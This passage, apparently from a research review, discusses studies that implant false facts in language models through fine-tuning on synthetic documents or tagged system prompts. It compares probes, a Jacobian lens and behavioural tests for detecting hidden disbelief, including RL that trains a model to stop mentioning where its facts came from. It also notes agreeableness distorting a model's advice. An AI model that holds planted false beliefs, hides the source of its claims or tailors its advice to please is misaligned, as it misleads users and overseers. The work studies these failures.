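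The adversarial probe detected most of the false facts. It missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about plausible earlier events. These were the facts that least contradicted what the model already knew. The others still differed from real knowledge in the model's activations, even when the standard probe classified them as true.

That difference does not have to be disbelief. The true implanted facts helped stop the probe from simply recognising artificial training data. But when the researchers examined an adversarial probe with a sparse autoencoder, some of its components responded to hypothetical scenarios and others to normal or conventional things. The artificial documents also used words for surprise more often than ordinary web pages did, and the probe may have learned to detect this. That would not necessarily indicate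 disbelief, since a person can remember that a fact was surprising without doubting it.

An auditor also could not easily use this method to find an unknown false belief, because it must be trained on examples of implanted facts. The behavioural tests do not need such examples and sometimes exposed the same uncertainty. One model used an inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

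Another behavioural test distinguished belief from pretence. The researchers told an unmodified model to pretend that a false fact was true, and it gave the expected answers in ordinary tests. When a wrong answer would have caused real harm, however, it abandoned the false fact far more often than the model trained on documents did, at least for the moderately plausible facts.

### False facts in the prompt

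Because training a separate model for each false fact is slow, Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model that would believe any fact placed between special tags in its system prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact in the tags before each document. They tested it on facts that were not in the training data.

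The belief rate is the share of answers that treat the fact as true without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, it rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Part of this increase came from the model no longer citing the prompt. In a smaller experiment, the original model followed the fact in 30% of its answers, but only 8% of its answers did so without citing the prompt.

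The trained model also gave up the tagged fact more often than models trained on a single fact in a test where the user asked whether it was sure and then claimed that authoritative sources said the opposite. This happened particularly when the fact was absurd or concerned events after the model's original training data ended.

Sutradhar and Roger looked for hidden disbelief with a Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an activation in the middle of a model would make more likely in its output. They counted words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". These words appeared often when the original model processed a tagged falsehood, but the trained model processed it much as it would a true statement.

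The original model's own answers did not follow the false facts, so the researchers had to give it text written by the trained model. Using the same text for both was a sensible control, because differences in wording could have affected the result if each model had read only its own answers. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) reports that a probe's readings depended on the tokens the model processed, whether or not the model had written them.

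The lens still provides only limited evidence of belief. The trained model showed fewer signs of falsity than the original for false statements outside the tags, so the training may have weakened its general tendency to flag errors. The researchers also fitted the lens to the original model, so it might not detect disbelief that the trained model represents differently.

Further training made the behavioural evidence harder to interpret. Sutradhar and Roger used reinforcement learning to reward answers that followed the fact and never mentioned the tags, including in the model's written reasoning. The belief rate rose on some tests that the training had not used, but the researchers acknowledge that the model could have learned to stop mentioning the tags without believing the facts any more than before.

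### Which measure to trust, and how to test it

On the behavioural view, Ministral's forced choices and its replies to users are both part of its stance, and the more useful measure is the one closest to the situation that matters. For example, the most direct way to learn what advice voters will receive is to sample that advice. For an implanted fact, the best evidence would come from difficult tasks, challenges to the fact and higher-stakes situations. A probe that distinguishes the fact from real knowledge would matter only if the difference eventually affected an answer.

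On the internal view, the probe is a better guide to Ministral's position than its advice, because training the model to be agreeable has distorted that advice. The adversarial probe's result is likewise a warning that an implanted fact may fail in some untested situation. People who hold this view have to explain why they trust one probe over another, since the standard and adversarial probes disagreed about the same kind of facts. They can't choose by accuracy alone, because both probes were accurate on the distinctions they had learned.

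A supporter of the several-stances view would say that Ministral has one stance when it chooses and another when it advises, just as the models in Kocielnik and colleagues' gambling experiment had separate directions for reports and actions. One probe works across framings, which is evidence against a complete separation. But this shows only that the same information is available in each framing, so different processes could still determine the choice and the advice.

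Fine-tuning could help decide between these views. A researcher could train Ministral to be less agreeable using only software questions, then check which side its policy advice favours. If the advice moves towards the side the probe identified, that would support the view that agreeableness had hidden a shared position. However, the probe and the forced choice predict the same side for most prompts. They disagree on only 12% of roughly 100 policy prompts, or about 12 informative cases, so the experiment would need many more questions.

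Training the forced choices directly would also help. If teaching Ministral to choose the other side on rent caps also changed its advice to users who had not stated a view, the two behaviours would probably share a cause. If its advice stayed the same, the several-stances view would become more plausible. Researchers would have to word the two tasks differently so that the model could not just repeat a phrase it had learned.

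A useful test for implanted facts would be to remove the adversarial probe's direction and repeat the challenges. Models should then defend the false facts more firmly if that direction represents doubt, but change little if it represents only the style of the training documents. A null result would be hard to interpret, though, because the model may store the same information elsewhere, as the ablation in the advice study suggests.

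In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain why no single test is likely to be enough. A prompt that makes a model contradict its earlier answer may lead it to say something it takes to be false, or may change what it takes to be true. Fine-tuning creates the same uncertainty. They compare this to a dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden, which may be trying to mislead its owner or may have learned that whining opens the door. They suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical, and testing models the same way, by changing one feature of the situation at a time.
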